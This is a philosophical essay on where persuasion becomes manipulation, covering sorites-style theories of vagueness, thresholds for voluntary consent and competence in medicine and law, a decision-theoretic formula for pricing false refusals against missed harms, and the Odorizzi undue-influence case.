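Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, treats a vague word as one whose meaning is incomplete. We could complete the meaning of "manipulation" in many ways, for example by deciding that it starts at the tenth recommendation or at the fortieth. Fine proposes that a vague sentence is true if and only if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise. "One recommendation is not manipulation" passes this test. "Fifteen recommendations are manipulation" is true on some ways of completing the word and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. The step premise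 is false on all of them, because each sets a highest number of recommendations that is still not manipulation, though that number varies. So the premise is false even though nobody can truthfully say of any particular step that manipulation begins there.

This theory also explains why some claims about borderline cases are plainly false. Fine imagines a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of making the words precise lets both apply at once. Persuasion and manipulation exclude each other in the same way in the continuum model, so although we may not be able to say whether the fifteenth call is persuasion or manipulation, it can't be both.

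The cost is a strange use of "some". Fine has to say that some number of calls is the last innocent one, while denying that there is any number of which this is true. He compares the premise about hairs on a bald man's head to the claim that if *n* straws don't break a camel's back, *n* + 1 straws won't either. That claim is tempting because any particular number of straws seems arbitrary, yet a broken back is not vague at all. Something similar happens to the patient. There is a definite morning on which he gives in, and nobody could have guessed the date. Only the description of what the doctor did is vague. (In a later paper Fine abandoned this approach for a new one.)

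### A hundred nearly true steps

Many people's first thought is that the doctor's conduct gradually becomes manipulation, and a theory that allows degrees of truth takes this literally. Statements can have any degree of truth from 0, completely false, to 1, completely true. Take a shorter series, which runs from 1 recommendation to 101, and suppose that each extra call makes "this is not manipulation" less true by 0.01. After *n* recommendations its degree of truth is

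T(*n*) = 1 − (*n* − 1)/100

| Recommendations | Truth of "not manipulation" | Truth of "manipulation" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 26 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 76 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 101 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The steps have degrees of truth as well. In the best-known system, which comes from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, an "if A, then B" statement is completely true when B is at least as true as A. Otherwise it falls short of 1 by exactly as much as B falls short of A:

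truth of "if A, then B" = 1 − (A − B)

Each step in the series leads to a statement that is 0.01 less true than the one before, so the step itself is 0.99 true. For example, "if 50 recommendations are not manipulation, then 51 are not" goes from a statement that is 0.51 true to one that is 0.50 true. We are inclined to accept each of the 100 steps because each is nearly true. But each step can lose 0.01 of truth, and over 100 steps these losses add up to 1, so "101 recommendations are not manipulation" is completely false.

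The reverse chain fails in the same way. It starts from "101 recommendations are manipulation", which is completely true. Each step down is also 0.99 true, but the chain ends with "one recommendation is manipulation", which is completely false.

The calculation depends on some made-up numbers, and critics of the theory ask what could justify choosing one set over another. The theory also gives odd results for borderline cases. At 51 recommendations, "this is manipulation and it isn't" comes out half true, because the usual rule makes a joint statement only as true as its less true part. Fine's blob raises the same problem, since "pink" and "red" are each half true of it and the rule therefore makes "pink and red" half true, although it is plainly false.

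The even slope is also an assumption, and often a bad one for influence, because phone calls are not all alike in the way grains of sand are. Suppose that after the fourth call the patient says, "Please don't ask me about this again." The fifth call alone might then lower the truth of "this is not manipulation" by 0.4. The step from four to five would be only 0.6 true, and few people would be tempted to accept it. Real conversations often contain moments like this, when someone refuses, bursts into tears, or asks a direct question and gets an evasive answer. In those cases we can say roughly where things went wrong, even though "manipulation" remains vague.

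### Judging one call at a time

Other philosophers blame the way we compare neighbouring cases. Like Williamson, Graff Fara believes in hidden boundaries, but she thinks they move with our interests. Someone choosing a cherry tree for her yard will treat two trees of almost the same height as equally tall, because telling them apart is more trouble than it's worth. She never finds the boundary of "tall", because it is never between the two trees she is looking at. Each step from one tree to the next seems true while she considers it, but the steps are not all true together.

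Diana Raffman suggested in 1994 that people who go through such a series step by step undergo something like a Gestalt shift, the sudden change that makes a drawing of a duck look like a rabbit. When they finally switch to the opposite word, they also apply it to the last few cases, which they had just described differently. This seems right about nagging. The patient may think for weeks that his doctor is conscientious. One morning it strikes him that she is badgering him, and last week's calls immediately look like badgering too, so he never judges two neighbouring calls differently at the same time.

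Critics object that this explains how people behave when they go through the series, while the puzzle is about the series itself, which would exist even if nobody went through it. That seems fair, but when we ask why the steps are so convincing, the psychology is probably what we want to know.

### The clear cases survive

The theories disagree about the middle of the series, but they all treat one plain recommendation as innocent and a thousand as manipulation. If there is a hidden cut-off, it lies somewhere between the two. If the meaning of "manipulation" is incomplete, every admissible way of completing it preserves these verdicts, because one that got the clear cases wrong would no longer be about manipulation. In the theory of degrees, the claim that the recommendations are manipulative has a truth value of 0 for one and 1 for a thousand. A shift in context can change the verdict on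 doubtful cases, but no ordinary context makes a single piece of honest advice manipulative.

So the chains give us no reason to believe that persuasion and manipulation are the same, or that all influence is manipulative, though either might be true for some other reason. Brown's example of Craig, whose enthusiastic doctor gave him a lopsided picture, is a reason to suspect that honest persuasion is rarer than it looks. But that suspicion is based on how people argue, and it would be just as strong if "manipulation" had a sharp boundary.

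A more radical response is to accept one of the chains. Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler argued in 1979 that words such as "heap" and "bald" apply to nothing. By the same reasoning, nobody has ever manipulated anyone. The reverse chain leads to the conclusion that everybody has. Accepting both chains leads to contradiction, and choosing one requires a reason that the chains themselves don't provide. This response also doesn't help the surgeon much. She wanted to show that there was something wrong with the charge against her, but the same reasoning counts equally against the statement that her patient is bald.

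### Arbitrary within limits

The claim that any line is arbitrary is easier to defend and has more supporters. Alexander Fischer makes a similar claim about the divisions on his continuum. Amaya holds that anyone who wants an exact boundary for "free" must stipulate one, as the law does with the age of adulthood.

Raffman's later theory, from 2014, gives the most helpful account of what is arbitrary and what isn't. She thinks that a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places. Considering ballerinas from oldest to youngest, one competent speaker may stop saying "old" at 33 and another at 32, and neither has made a mistake. Each choice is arbitrary in the sense that nothing favours it over its neighbours. But speakers have no such freedom at the ends of the range, and calling a 20-year-old ballerina old would be wrong.

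The same goes for the doctor. One colleague may say that her calls became manipulation at the eighth, and another at the twelfth, and neither can accuse the other of misunderstanding the word. A third colleague who draws the line before the first call, or after the nine-hundredth, is mistaken. "Any line is arbitrary" is therefore roughly true within the doubtful region and false outside it. Williamson believes there is one correct line, but he would agree that any line we picked would be a guess.

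People who complain that a line is arbitrary may really be objecting that a serious verdict could depend on a trivial difference. John Fischer, a philosopher of free will, thinks our status as morally responsible agents shouldn't depend on whether the laws of nature have probabilities of 0.99 or 1.0. The objection has force when a great deal follows from a yes-or-no answer. Williamson (2016) gives the example of a council that charges someone with dumping a heap of sand in a public place, where a large fine might depend on the meaning of "heap". The objection has much less force against ordinary moral criticism. We can blame the doctor a little for the tenth call and a lot for the five-hundredth, and nothing important has to happen at any particular call.

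A small difference can also matter more than it seems when the same choice recurs. Dorothy Edgington describes a dieter who doesn't care about the difference one chocolate will make to his weight. He is right about each chocolate, but he can reason this way until he has eaten the whole box. The doctor can reason the same way each morning before she picks up the phone.

### Why influence is harder than sand

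Piles of sand can vary in other ways, but the number of grains mostly determines whether a pile is a heap. Similarly, the doctor's series changes only the number of calls. Actual influence rarely varies in just one way. Over the months, the doctor may also exaggerate the danger a bit, sound a bit hurt when the patient refuses, and start calling in the evenings, when the patient is tired.

Felicia Ackerman calls the resulting problem "combinatorial vagueness". She connects the word "manipulation" with features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses, inhibiting rational deliberation and being unethical. No single feature settles whether something is manipulation. Exactly three of these six features can be combined in 20 ways, and someone might know for certain which three are present and still not know whether the combination amounts to manipulation.

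Judgements about one combination also don't carry over to others. If 500 grains make a heap, then so do 501, and one verdict settles thousands of cases. But if pressure and shrewdness together make an influence manipulative, we can't infer much about whether deceptiveness and shrewdness do too. The theory of degrees has a similar problem, because it assumes that any two statements are comparable in truth. According to the encyclopedia's entry on the sorites, this fails even for colours. Two reddish patches may differ in hue, brightness and saturation, so we can't say either is redder. The numbers in the table made sense only because nothing varied except the calls.

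People also disagree about which features influence must have to count as manipulation. The philosopher Justin D'Ambrosio writes in *Clouds and conceptual analysis* that when he defined manipulation as intentional influence that is covertly uncooperative, audience members told him he was obviously wrong and offered different definitions. He estimates that the literature contains perhaps twenty definitions. They agree about most ordinary cases but disagree about borderline ones, for example over whether anyone can manipulate a person unintentionally. He thinks that English doesn't settle which definition is correct, and that people should choose one based on what they want it for.

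D'Ambrosio distinguishes this from ordinary vagueness, in which a case may have too little of some quantity. The doctor's series shows why the distinction matters. If manipulation has to be covert, a doctor who calls a thousand times and hides nothing probably hasn't manipulated anyone, because she is as open on the last day as on the first. Someone who accepts this definition will agree that a thousand recommendations are not manipulation, but he will conclude this from the definition, not by small steps from one call to the next. Neither more calls nor a better theory of vagueness will change his mind.

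This weakens the claim that a thousand calls are a clear case. They are a clear case under the definitions of Faden and Beauchamp, and for anyone who counts nagging as manipulation. Iago, who combines secrecy, lies and malice, is a safer choice for the far end of a series because almost every definition covers him. The series would then have to vary several features at once, and its middle would contain cases that are doubtful for two reasons. They may not involve quite enough pressure or deceit, and it may be unsettled whether pressure without deceit counts as manipulation.

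Giving the doubtful region its own name doesn't avoid a sharp cut-off. Suppose we say that one to five calls are persuasion, six to forty are borderline, and more than forty are manipulation. Then the fifth call is clearly innocent and the sixth isn't, which is no easier to believe than a sudden change between fourteen and fifteen, and we now have two sharp lines to defend instead of one. The encyclopedia's entry on vagueness compares the borderline region to twilight, which lies between day and night but doesn't start at any definite moment. Philosophers call it higher-order vagueness when some cases are on the borderline of being borderline. In Fine's example, Herbert is a borderline case of a bald man, and James, who has slightly fewer hairs, may be a borderline case of a borderline case.

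Some philosophers think that higher-order vagueness is an illusion, because nobody talks about borderline borderline cases. Its defenders answer that the phrase makes sense, but people avoid it because it is confusing. The defenders seem to be right, at least about influence. A colleague who is unsure whether the doctor's tenth call was manipulation may also be unsure whether the sixth was a borderline case.

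Collins, in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*, thinks that higher-order vagueness defeats theories like Fine's, and hopes that logics with degrees of truth will do better. It isn't obvious that they do. A theory with infinitely many degrees draws a sharp line between statements that are 0.50 true and statements that are even slightly truer, and likewise at every other degree. Mark Sainsbury comments that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". A defender can reply that adding degrees does improve the theory, just as adding sides to a polygon makes it a better model of a circle.

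By Williamson's principle, a doctor can know that a call to her patient is innocent, rather than manipulative, only if one more call would be innocent too. The calls she can be sure about therefore run out before the innocent ones do, and for the same reason she can't know exactly where they run out. But she can ring once to check that he understood the advice, since one call is far from either limit.

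## How can a yes-or-no rule be drawn on a scale?

A doctor deciding whether to ring a patient again can keep well away from doubtful cases, but a surgeon with a signed consent form often has to decide one. Her patient may have signed partly because he wanted the operation and partly because his family pressured him, and she must still either operate or not.

In *Scalar Properties, Binary Judgments* (2008), the legal philosopher Larry Alexander finds it puzzling that we usually judge an act to be either forbidden or permissible, even though the judgement often depends on a property that comes in degrees. Suppose, for example, that we could score how voluntary a patient's consent to surgery was from 0 to 100, and that 60 was enough. Operating on a patient who scored 60 would be ordinary surgery, while operating on one who scored 59 would be a serious wrong, although their consent was almost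 equally voluntary.

Solving the sorites paradox would not solve this puzzle. If Williamson is right, there is an exact line that we can never find. But even if somebody found it, we could still ask why so much should depend on one point out of a hundred.

### Letting wrongness come in degrees

The most direct response is to deny that wrongness changes abruptly at any point on the scale. If voluntariness comes in degrees, perhaps wrongness does too, and operating on the patient who scores 59 is only very slightly worse than operating on the one who scores 60. Some legal scholars take a similar view of rape cases, arguing that a partly free agreement could make the offence less serious without excusing it.

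Segev (2021), in *Continuity in Morality and Law*, examines the general argument that because morality usually changes gradually and the law should usually track morality, the law should often change gradually too. At present it often doesn't. After the same serious accident, a driver who was very slightly careless may owe millions, while one who was just careful enough owes nothing.

Segev points out that most people think morality jumps as well. Under standard utilitarianism, for example, the act that produces the most wellbeing is obligatory, and it is wrong to choose one that produces even slightly less. If morality does jump, the two drivers differ in an important way, and the law is right to treat them very differently. Segev himself thinks the common view is mistaken and prefers scalar consequentialism, which Alastair Norcross defends in *Morality by Degrees*. As McElwee (2022) explains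 in *Right and Wrong*, this theory drops obligation and permission from the basic verdicts of ethics and only ranks the available acts by how good their consequences are.

Norcross thinks it is suspect to derive absolute verdicts from gradable properties, and that any threshold would be arbitrary. Lawlor (2009), in *The Rejection of Scalar Consequentialism*, replies that Norcross is mistaken about the first point and can't justify the second. Lawlor seems right that the step from degrees to a verdict is harmless in itself. Driving examiners, for example, pass or fail people on a skill that comes in degrees, and nobody thinks this shows a misunderstanding of skill.

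The scalar view works well for blame. We can think a little worse of a surgeon who ignored mild family pressure on a patient and a lot worse of one who ignored a threat. It has more trouble with permission, because a patient's refusal does more than count against the operation. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, hold that a competent person's right to control her body gives her a claim that others not touch her without permission. They accept that stronger moral reasons can sometimes outweigh the claim. Even so, the claim lets the patient decide whether to have the operation, and doesn't just make operating rank lower among the surgeon's options.

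The philosopher Peterson holds instead that rightness comes in degrees whenever no available act is best in every morally relevant respect. If operating today is best for the patient's health and waiting is best for his freedom, each act is partly right. This describes the surgeon's predicament well, but she still has to choose between them.

Even if wrongness comes in degrees, it doesn't follow that rules should. Segev notes that the reasons for gradual laws also support simple ones. A gradual law can spare a slightly careless driver a penalty he doesn't deserve, but a clear rule can also prevent undeserved suffering, because people know what it allows. Which effect is larger depends on facts about a particular place and time that nobody has collected. Segev thinks the law is as likely to be too gradual as not gradual enough.

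Katz and Sandroni (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, give a further reason why courts make yes-or-no decisions. To give someone 60 percent of a treatment because he is 60 percent of the way to qualifying for it, a court must be able to rank the cases in between, and they argue that this usually can't be done. For example, the order of the doctor who threatened her patient and the doctor who concealed the change of diet depended on how much weight pressure got against damage to understanding. A rule with separate cut-offs for pressure and understanding avoids this problem, because a court has to decide only whether pressure is too high or understanding too low, without weighing one against the other.

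### A line drawn for a purpose

Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, imagines a hundred women lined up by height and someone who has to mark where "tall" begins. The task makes no sense until we know what the mark is for. If the women need to reach the top shelf of a closet, the mark belongs at the height needed to reach it. If they are trying out for professional basketball, the mark belongs much higher, and its position is less exact.

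Kolber thinks courts often ask jurors to draw a line without telling them what it is for. In many American states, a driver who kills someone recklessly commits manslaughter, but he commits murder if he showed "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Recklessness increases smoothly from one to the other. Courts rarely give jurors examples from real cases, and they usually don't tell them what sentence each verdict carries. If jurors knew that manslaughter carried up to ten years and murder at least eleven, they could ask whether this driver deserved more than ten. Where possible, Kolber would also make the consequences increase gradually, so that drawing the line in slightly the wrong place would do only slight harm.

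Beauchamp and Childress, in *Respect for Autonomy*, likewise rely on the objective of the decision to keep their cut-off for substantial autonomy from being arbitrary. For surgery, the objective is that the patient, not the surgeon or the family, decides whether to have the operation. He therefore needs to know roughly what will happen to him with and without it, and to be able to refuse. The objective can thus help determine which facts and kinds of pressure matter, and it rules out absurdly high or low thresholds. But it can't settle whether a cut-off of 60 is better than 59, just as playing basketball, unlike reaching a particular shelf, requires no exact minimum height.

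Medical ethicists have answered this question most fully for competence, a person's ability to make a decision. Competence is the ability to perform a particular task, so a man who can't manage his finances may still be able to decide whether to join a medical study. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp compare two patients facing an operation, an experienced surgeon and a frightened young soldier, and expect the surgeon to be better able to decide. They hold that competence runs from full to none "without discernible breaks".

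They nevertheless insist on a cut-off, because hospitals act on the judgement. If a patient is competent, the staff must give him the information and accept his answer, and if his family is pressing him, they should try to ease the pressure. If he isn't, the staff give the information to somebody else, who decides for him. A hospital can't do half of each, so it has to sort people into two groups even though their abilities don't divide that way. Beauchamp and Childress later clarified the vocabulary. They say that abilities come in degrees but think it confusing to speak of degrees of competence, a word they keep for the yes-or-no judgement.

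DeGrazia and Millum say that everyone who meets the critical threshold has the same autonomy rights, so nobody loses by being only just above it. This seems to be the best part of the case for thresholds. If the right to refuse surgery grew with ability, the experienced surgeon would have a stronger right to refuse than the young soldier, and a clever relative might claim to decide for a less clever one. Once the soldier is able to run his own life, nobody gains authority over him by being better at it.

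Different decisions can have different thresholds without giving up this equality. In the United Kingdom, people can consent to sex at sixteen but can't vote in a general election until eighteen. At the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health, assessors test whether volunteers understand the particular study they might join. DeGrazia and Millum suggest that every decision might require the same ability, which a person may have for easy decisions and lack for hard ones. For example, young children can choose their clothes but can't choose a pension.

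To draw a line for competence, somebody has to choose which abilities matter, how much of them is enough, and how to test for them. Whether a given patient passes is a factual matter only after the first two choices are made, and those depend on values. Some standards require only that patients can express a preference, while others require them to give reasons that mention risks and benefits, or even to make a decision that a reasonable person would make. Beauchamp and Childress describe a man who pulled out one of his eyes and cut off a hand because of his unusual religious beliefs. An institution found him incompetent, although he generally behaved competently and his actions followed logically from his beliefs. He could pass any test of whether he understood his situation and reasoned coherently, but he would fail a test of whether his decision was reasonable.

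### Valid consent and accepted consent

A hospital can't directly observe how freely a patient decided, so it relies on rules about forms, explanations and witnesses. As a result, a patient's consent can meet one of Faden and Beauchamp's two senses of "informed consent" (an autonomous authorization, or whatever the rules accept) without meeting the other.

Carol, who gave her twin a kidney while legally too young, had consented autonomously but not by the rules. Consent can also satisfy the rules without being autonomous. Faden and Beauchamp cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form is valid if a reasonable person would have understood the explanation, even if the patient didn't. A patient who heard no explanation has still validly consented if a reasonable person would have agreed after hearing one. The physician Jay Katz thought that American courts had turned informed consent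 into a "cruel hoax", because they mostly required doctors to warn patients about risks and neglected the idea of shared decisions. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, he was judging consent under the rules by the standard of autonomous consent, and they agree that this is the right standard.

People easily confuse two lines. One marks where a patient's decision becomes his own. The other is set by things that a hospital can check, such as a signature, the patient's age or a day's wait. This second line can be perfectly sharp without implying that anything important happens on a young person's birthday, because it only has to pick out roughly the right people.

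How many mistakes may such rules make? Faden and Beauchamp say that there is no rational way to require that 60, 80 or 100 percent of accepted consents be autonomous. They compare sets of rules instead. Other things being equal, one set is morally better than another if it does better in three ways:

- more patients give autonomous consent
- the hospital refuses fewer autonomous consents
- the hospital accepts fewer consents that aren't autonomous

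A hypothetical hospital asks a thousand patients to agree to a procedure. It could accept any signature, have a nurse check that patients understand before they sign, or also require a one-day wait between the check and the signature.

| Rule | Autonomous consents | Autonomous consents refused | Non-autonomous consents accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 800 | 20 | 150 |
| Signature and check | 820 | 10 | 100 |
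| Signature, check and a day's wait | 840 | 60 | 40 |

Adding the check improves all three numbers, so the test ranks it above a bare signature. With the wait added, more patients decide for themselves and the hospital accepts far fewer bad consents, but it also turns away fifty more people who had really agreed, perhaps because they couldn't come back the next day. The test therefore doesn't rank either option above the other, and it wouldn't even if the wait prevented a hundred bad consents for each good one lost.

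Stricter rules often have this effect, so the test gives no answer in many cases where a hospital needs one. Faden and Beauchamp recognize that rules must balance several concerns, including what a hospital can fairly ask of its staff and how a rule affects patients' health. They put the burden of proof on anyone whose rules stray from autonomous consent, but they don't say how to trade one kind of error against the other.

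### Pricing the two mistakes

A standard calculation from decision theory supplies the missing step. Suppose a hospital committee has to decide whether staff may use a particular influence on patients, such as bringing up an operation at a stressful moment. The influence is "over the line" if it leaves a patient without substantial autonomy, and the committee can estimate the probability *p* that it is. Forbidding an influence that was fine causes a loss, C_false, and allowing one that was over the line causes a loss, C_miss. Correct decisions cause no loss.

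If the committee forbids the influence, it makes a mistake only if the influence was fine, which has probability 1 − *p*. So the expected cost of forbidding is

(1 − *p*) × C_false

If it allows the influence, it makes a mistake only if the influence was over the line, so the expected cost of allowing is

*p* × C_miss

The committee should forbid when allowing has the higher expected cost:

*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false

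Multiplying out the right-hand side and moving the *p* terms to the left gives

*p* × (C_miss + C_false) > C_false

and therefore

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the cut-off. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is one half, so the committee should forbid whatever is more likely than not to be over the line. Courts also use cut-offs. The economist Friedman points out in *mapping problems* that courts must turn a continuous degree of certainty about guilt into a verdict, and that the law puts the line at "more likely than not" for a civil wrong and "beyond a reasonable doubt" for a crime. The formula gives a reason for the difference. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

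Suppose a doctor wants to raise sterilization with women who are in labour. Some already want it and may find the moment convenient. Others are exhausted and frightened and may agree to almost anything. The committee thinks there is a 30 percent chance that this influence is over the line. If the rule wrongly turns a woman away, she can ask again later but may then need a separate operation, and the committee rates this harm at 10. It rates the harm of sterilizing a woman who didn't really agree at 90, because sterilization is very hard to undo. The cut-off is 10 / (10 + 90), or 0.1. Since 0.3 is above it, the committee should forbid the practice.

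Suppose a nurse tells patients in a waiting room that most people their age have already had a flu shot, and the committee again puts the chance that this is over the line at 30 percent. If the committee bans this by mistake, some people will miss a shot they would have been glad to have, which counts as a harm of 4. If it permits this by mistake, someone will get a sore arm and a shot he didn't quite choose, which counts as a harm of 1. The cut-off is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80 percent. Since 30 percent is below that, the committee should let the nurse carry on.

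| | C_false | C_miss | Cut-off | Expected cost of forbidding | Expected cost of allowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterilization during labour | 10 | 90 | 0.1 | 7 | 27 |
| Flu shot | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

American regulators drew a similar line for publicly funded sterilization. The federal rules forbid doctors to obtain consent during labour and require most women to wait thirty days after signing. This turns away some women who have made up their minds, which defenders of the rules accept because of the history of forced sterilization.

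The same costs settle the hospital's problem with the day's wait. We can multiply each refused autonomous consent by C_false and each accepted non-autonomous one by C_miss. At the sterilization prices, a bare signature costs 13,700, the check costs 9,100, and the check with a wait costs 4,200, so the wait is easily worth it. At the flu-shot prices, the figures are 230, 140 and 280, and the wait is the worst of the three rules. (This leaves out the twenty extra autonomous consents that the wait produces, which would need a price of their own.)

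The cut-off depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. Higher stakes therefore don't justify a stricter rule if they make both mistakes worse in the same proportion. If Carol's hospital had refused her kidney because her sister's plight put pressure on her, her sister might have died. If that mistake is as bad as taking a kidney from an unwilling woman, the cut-off is one half, not one tenth.

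People often forget one of the two harms when they consider payment for medical research. Guidelines from an international council tell researchers not to offer so much money that people join against their better judgement. DeGrazia and Millum agree that an offer would be a problem if it led someone to do what she wouldn't do if she were thinking clearly. But the limited evidence they know of suggests that payment doesn't impair people's judgement, which would make *p* small. Low payments can also do harm. In their example, researchers infect volunteers with malaria to test a drug. Such studies usually pay several thousand pounds, but these researchers cut the fee to £500 because local people are desperate for work. A committee that thinks only about undue inducement might approve the cut.

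The formula also gives an answer to Alexander. Suppose there is no hidden fact about whether an influence is over the line, only a degree of control between 0 and 1. If the harm of allowing the influence rises in proportion to that degree, and the harm of forbidding it falls in proportion, the calculation is the same, with the degree of control in place of *p*. Both harms change smoothly, and the best choice switches where one overtakes the other. The switch is abrupt because the committee has only two choices, not because the influence itself changes abruptly at that point. A wrong choice near the cut-off also does little extra harm, because the expected harms of the two choices are equal at the cut-off. In the sterilization case, the expected harm of allowing an influence with a *p* of 0.12 is only 2 more than that of forbidding it, while with a *p* of 0.5 it is 40 more.

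Giving the committee a third choice makes the jump smaller still. Suppose the doctor can ask a woman again the next day, at a loss of 2, and that what she wants will be clear by then. With the losses from the sterilization example, asking again is best whenever *p* is between about 0.02 and 0.8. Outside that range, the committee should simply allow or forbid.

A critic may object that operating on someone without her consent violates her rights and shouldn't be weighed against other people's convenience. We can reflect this in the formula by making C_miss very large, but the cut-off then falls towards zero. No hospital can be completely sure that any patient's consent is autonomous, so a hospital that allowed no trade-off would have to stop all surgery. The critic can still reasonably demand a very low cut-off and object to setting C_miss by what the hospital would pay in damages.

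The numbers are judgements, and two committees may disagree about them, but they often don't need to be exact. With the sterilization costs, a committee that can only place *p* between 0.15 and 0.6 already knows enough to decide.

### Should competence depend on what is at stake?

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock apply similar reasoning to competence. Beauchamp and Childress quote them as holding that "no single standard of decision-making competence is adequate", because the right level depends on the consequences of the decision. The same child might be competent to decide about a tranquilizer but not about surgery. A US presidential commission proposed a sliding scale of this sort, which Grisso and Appelbaum compare to a balance with one cup for autonomy and one for protection. The balance starts out tilted towards autonomy, and a serious risk adds weight to the protection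 side.

Beauchamp and Childress find this attractive but confused. They agree that a harder decision takes more ability, so a patient may need more ability to decide about spinal fusion than about a mild tranquilizer. But a riskier decision isn't necessarily harder. Suppose a doctor explains two pills in equally simple words. The first kills one patient in a hundred thousand, and the second kills one in ten. A patient who understands both explanations equally well is equally able to decide about both. Raising the standard for the dangerous pill makes his competence depend on the pill's risk, which isn't a fact about him.

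They would instead require the doctor to be surer that the patient has the ability when the decision is more dangerous. Some American statutes already work this way for advance directives, which set out what treatment a person wants if she later can't decide. These statutes require stronger evidence that she is competent to write a directive than that she is competent to revoke one.

In practice the two proposals often lead to the same decisions. Suppose a test of understanding runs from 0 to 100, a patient needs 50 for decisions of this difficulty, and the result is usually within ten points of the truth. On Beauchamp and Childress's proposal, a doctor might accept a 52 for the safe pill but want 65 for the dangerous one, to be confident that the patient is really above 50. Buchanan and Brock would also want a higher score for the dangerous pill, but because they think that choice requires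 more ability. The proposals lead to different decisions only if the test is perfect and shows that the patient is at exactly 52. Then Beauchamp and Childress have to let him take the dangerous pill, while Buchanan and Brock can still stop him.

On this case, Beauchamp and Childress seem right. DeGrazia and Millum quote Joel Feinberg's view that self-rule requires a right to be mistaken and to take big risks, and little of that right remains if it shrinks whenever the risk is big. The error formula, with *p* read as a probability, also supports their view. It counts a bad result as a loss only if the decision wasn't the patient's own, so the danger of the pill affects how sure the doctor must be, not how able the patient must be. If *p* is read as a degree of control instead, the formula comes closer to Buchanan and Brock's view.

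Even if the scale applies to evidence rather than ability, the doctor's opinion about what is good for the patient can still affect whether the patient's opinion counts. The psychiatrist Willard Gaylin argued that when a treatment is safe and very beneficial, we should be quick to accept a child's yes and slow to accept a child's no. Applied to adults, this would mean that a patient who agrees with his doctor passes easily, while one who disagrees has to prove his competence. This probably happens to some extent already, since Beauchamp and Childress note that doctors mostly look into competence when a decision is complex and risky or when a patient turns down their recommendation. One reason to treat the two answers differently is that wrongly accepting a refusal of a life-saving drug is usually worse than wrongly accepting an agreement to take it. The legal presumption that adults are competent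 limits the harm to patients who disagree, because it makes the doctor prove that they are not competent.

### A list instead of a number

Courts dealt with pressure short of a threat long before anyone proposed a formula, and they usually do so without estimating probabilities. The law of undue influence lets people cancel agreements they made under excessive persuasion. A much-cited example is the California case *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966).

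In June 1964 the police arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity. After he had been questioned and released on bail, and had gone about forty hours without sleep, his school district's superintendent and his principal came to his apartment. By his account, they told him that they had his best interests at heart and that he should resign at once, as there was no time to consult a lawyer. They said the district would dismiss him and publicize the arrest if he refused, but that if he resigned, nobody would hear of it and he could teach elsewhere. He signed. A court later dismissed the charges, but the district refused to take him back, and he sued to cancel his resignation.

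The appeal court rejected his claim of duress, because the district was legally entitled to start dismissing him, and a threat to do something lawful in good faith isn't duress. It decided that he might still have a case for undue influence, which it described as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". This is close to the way Faden and Beauchamp separate the intimidated patient from the convinced one. The court looked for unusual weakness on one side and excessive pressure on the other, and held that the two in combination make an influence undue. It then listed the usual signs of excessive pressure:

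- discussing the matter at an unusual or inappropriate time
- completing it in an unusual place
- insisting that the person finish it at once
- heavily stressing the bad consequences of delay
- using several persuaders against one person
- the absence of anyone to advise that person
- telling him that there is no time to consult a lawyer or financial adviser

Under Odorizzi, a court may call persuasion excessive if "a number of these elements" are present together, but the opinion doesn't give a number or weights. Odorizzi's account contained all seven, so the court didn't need to draw a line. It only allowed him to try to prove that the officials had overcome his will.

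The list's advantage is that a court can check most of it. Faden and Beauchamp's test depends on whether Odorizzi could have refused, which nobody can observe, but witnesses can say how many people were in the room and what time they came. People who want to stay within the law can also use the list. A superintendent who comes alone during working hours and tells the teacher to call a lawyer has removed most of the signs of pressure, whatever the exact threshold is. The court also considers the person's weakness, which a list of tactics would miss, since the same visit might have had little effect on a well-rested man.

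A list like this suits the kind of pressure it was written for, such as the ambush by Odorizzi's visitors. The doctor who recommends a statin every morning for nearly three years doesn't hurry her patient, brings nobody with her, and leaves him plenty of time to ask someone else. If she calls during office hours, she shows almost none of the seven signs. A court could still find that she had worn him down, because the list was never meant to be complete, but it would have to look beyond the seven signs to the number of calls.

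## Can the degree of influence be measured?

A court can count the doctor's calls, but the count doesn't measure how far she controlled her patient, because some patients resist pressure much longer than others. The committee that estimated a 30 percent chance that an influence was over the line would also need a basis for that figure. Researchers have tried three kinds of evidence: how free people say they felt, what technique the influencer used, and whether people's beliefs or choices changed.

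### Asking people how free they felt

Faden and Beauchamp's subjective standard is about the actual patient, so the obvious way to apply it is to ask her. Nelson and colleagues proposed a questionnaire for this, the Decision Making Control Instrument, alongside their account of voluntary consent. It records how much people feel they controlled a decision themselves and how free they feel from control by others. Nelson and colleagues expect the answers to help institutions choose better procedures for obtaining consent to research.

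A different questionnaire, the MacArthur Perceived Coercion Scale, is the most widely used. Gardner, Hoge and colleagues (1993), in *Two Scales for Measuring Patients' Perceptions of Coercion During Mental Hospital Admission*, presented it for people entering psychiatric hospitals, where both legal and informal coercion are common. In its short form, the patient answers true or false to five statements, which amount to these:

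- She felt free to do as she liked about coming in.
- She chose to come.
- Coming was her own idea.
- She had a lot of control over whether she went in.
- Nobody had more influence on this than she did.

Each "false" adds a point, so scores run from 0 to 5. Gardner and colleagues found the answers highly consistent, so a patient who felt coerced by one question's standard usually felt coerced by the others'. Rain, Williams and colleagues (2003) report in *Perceived Coercion at Hospital Admission and Adherence to Mental Health Treatment* that the scores also stay stable over time and closely match those from longer interviews.

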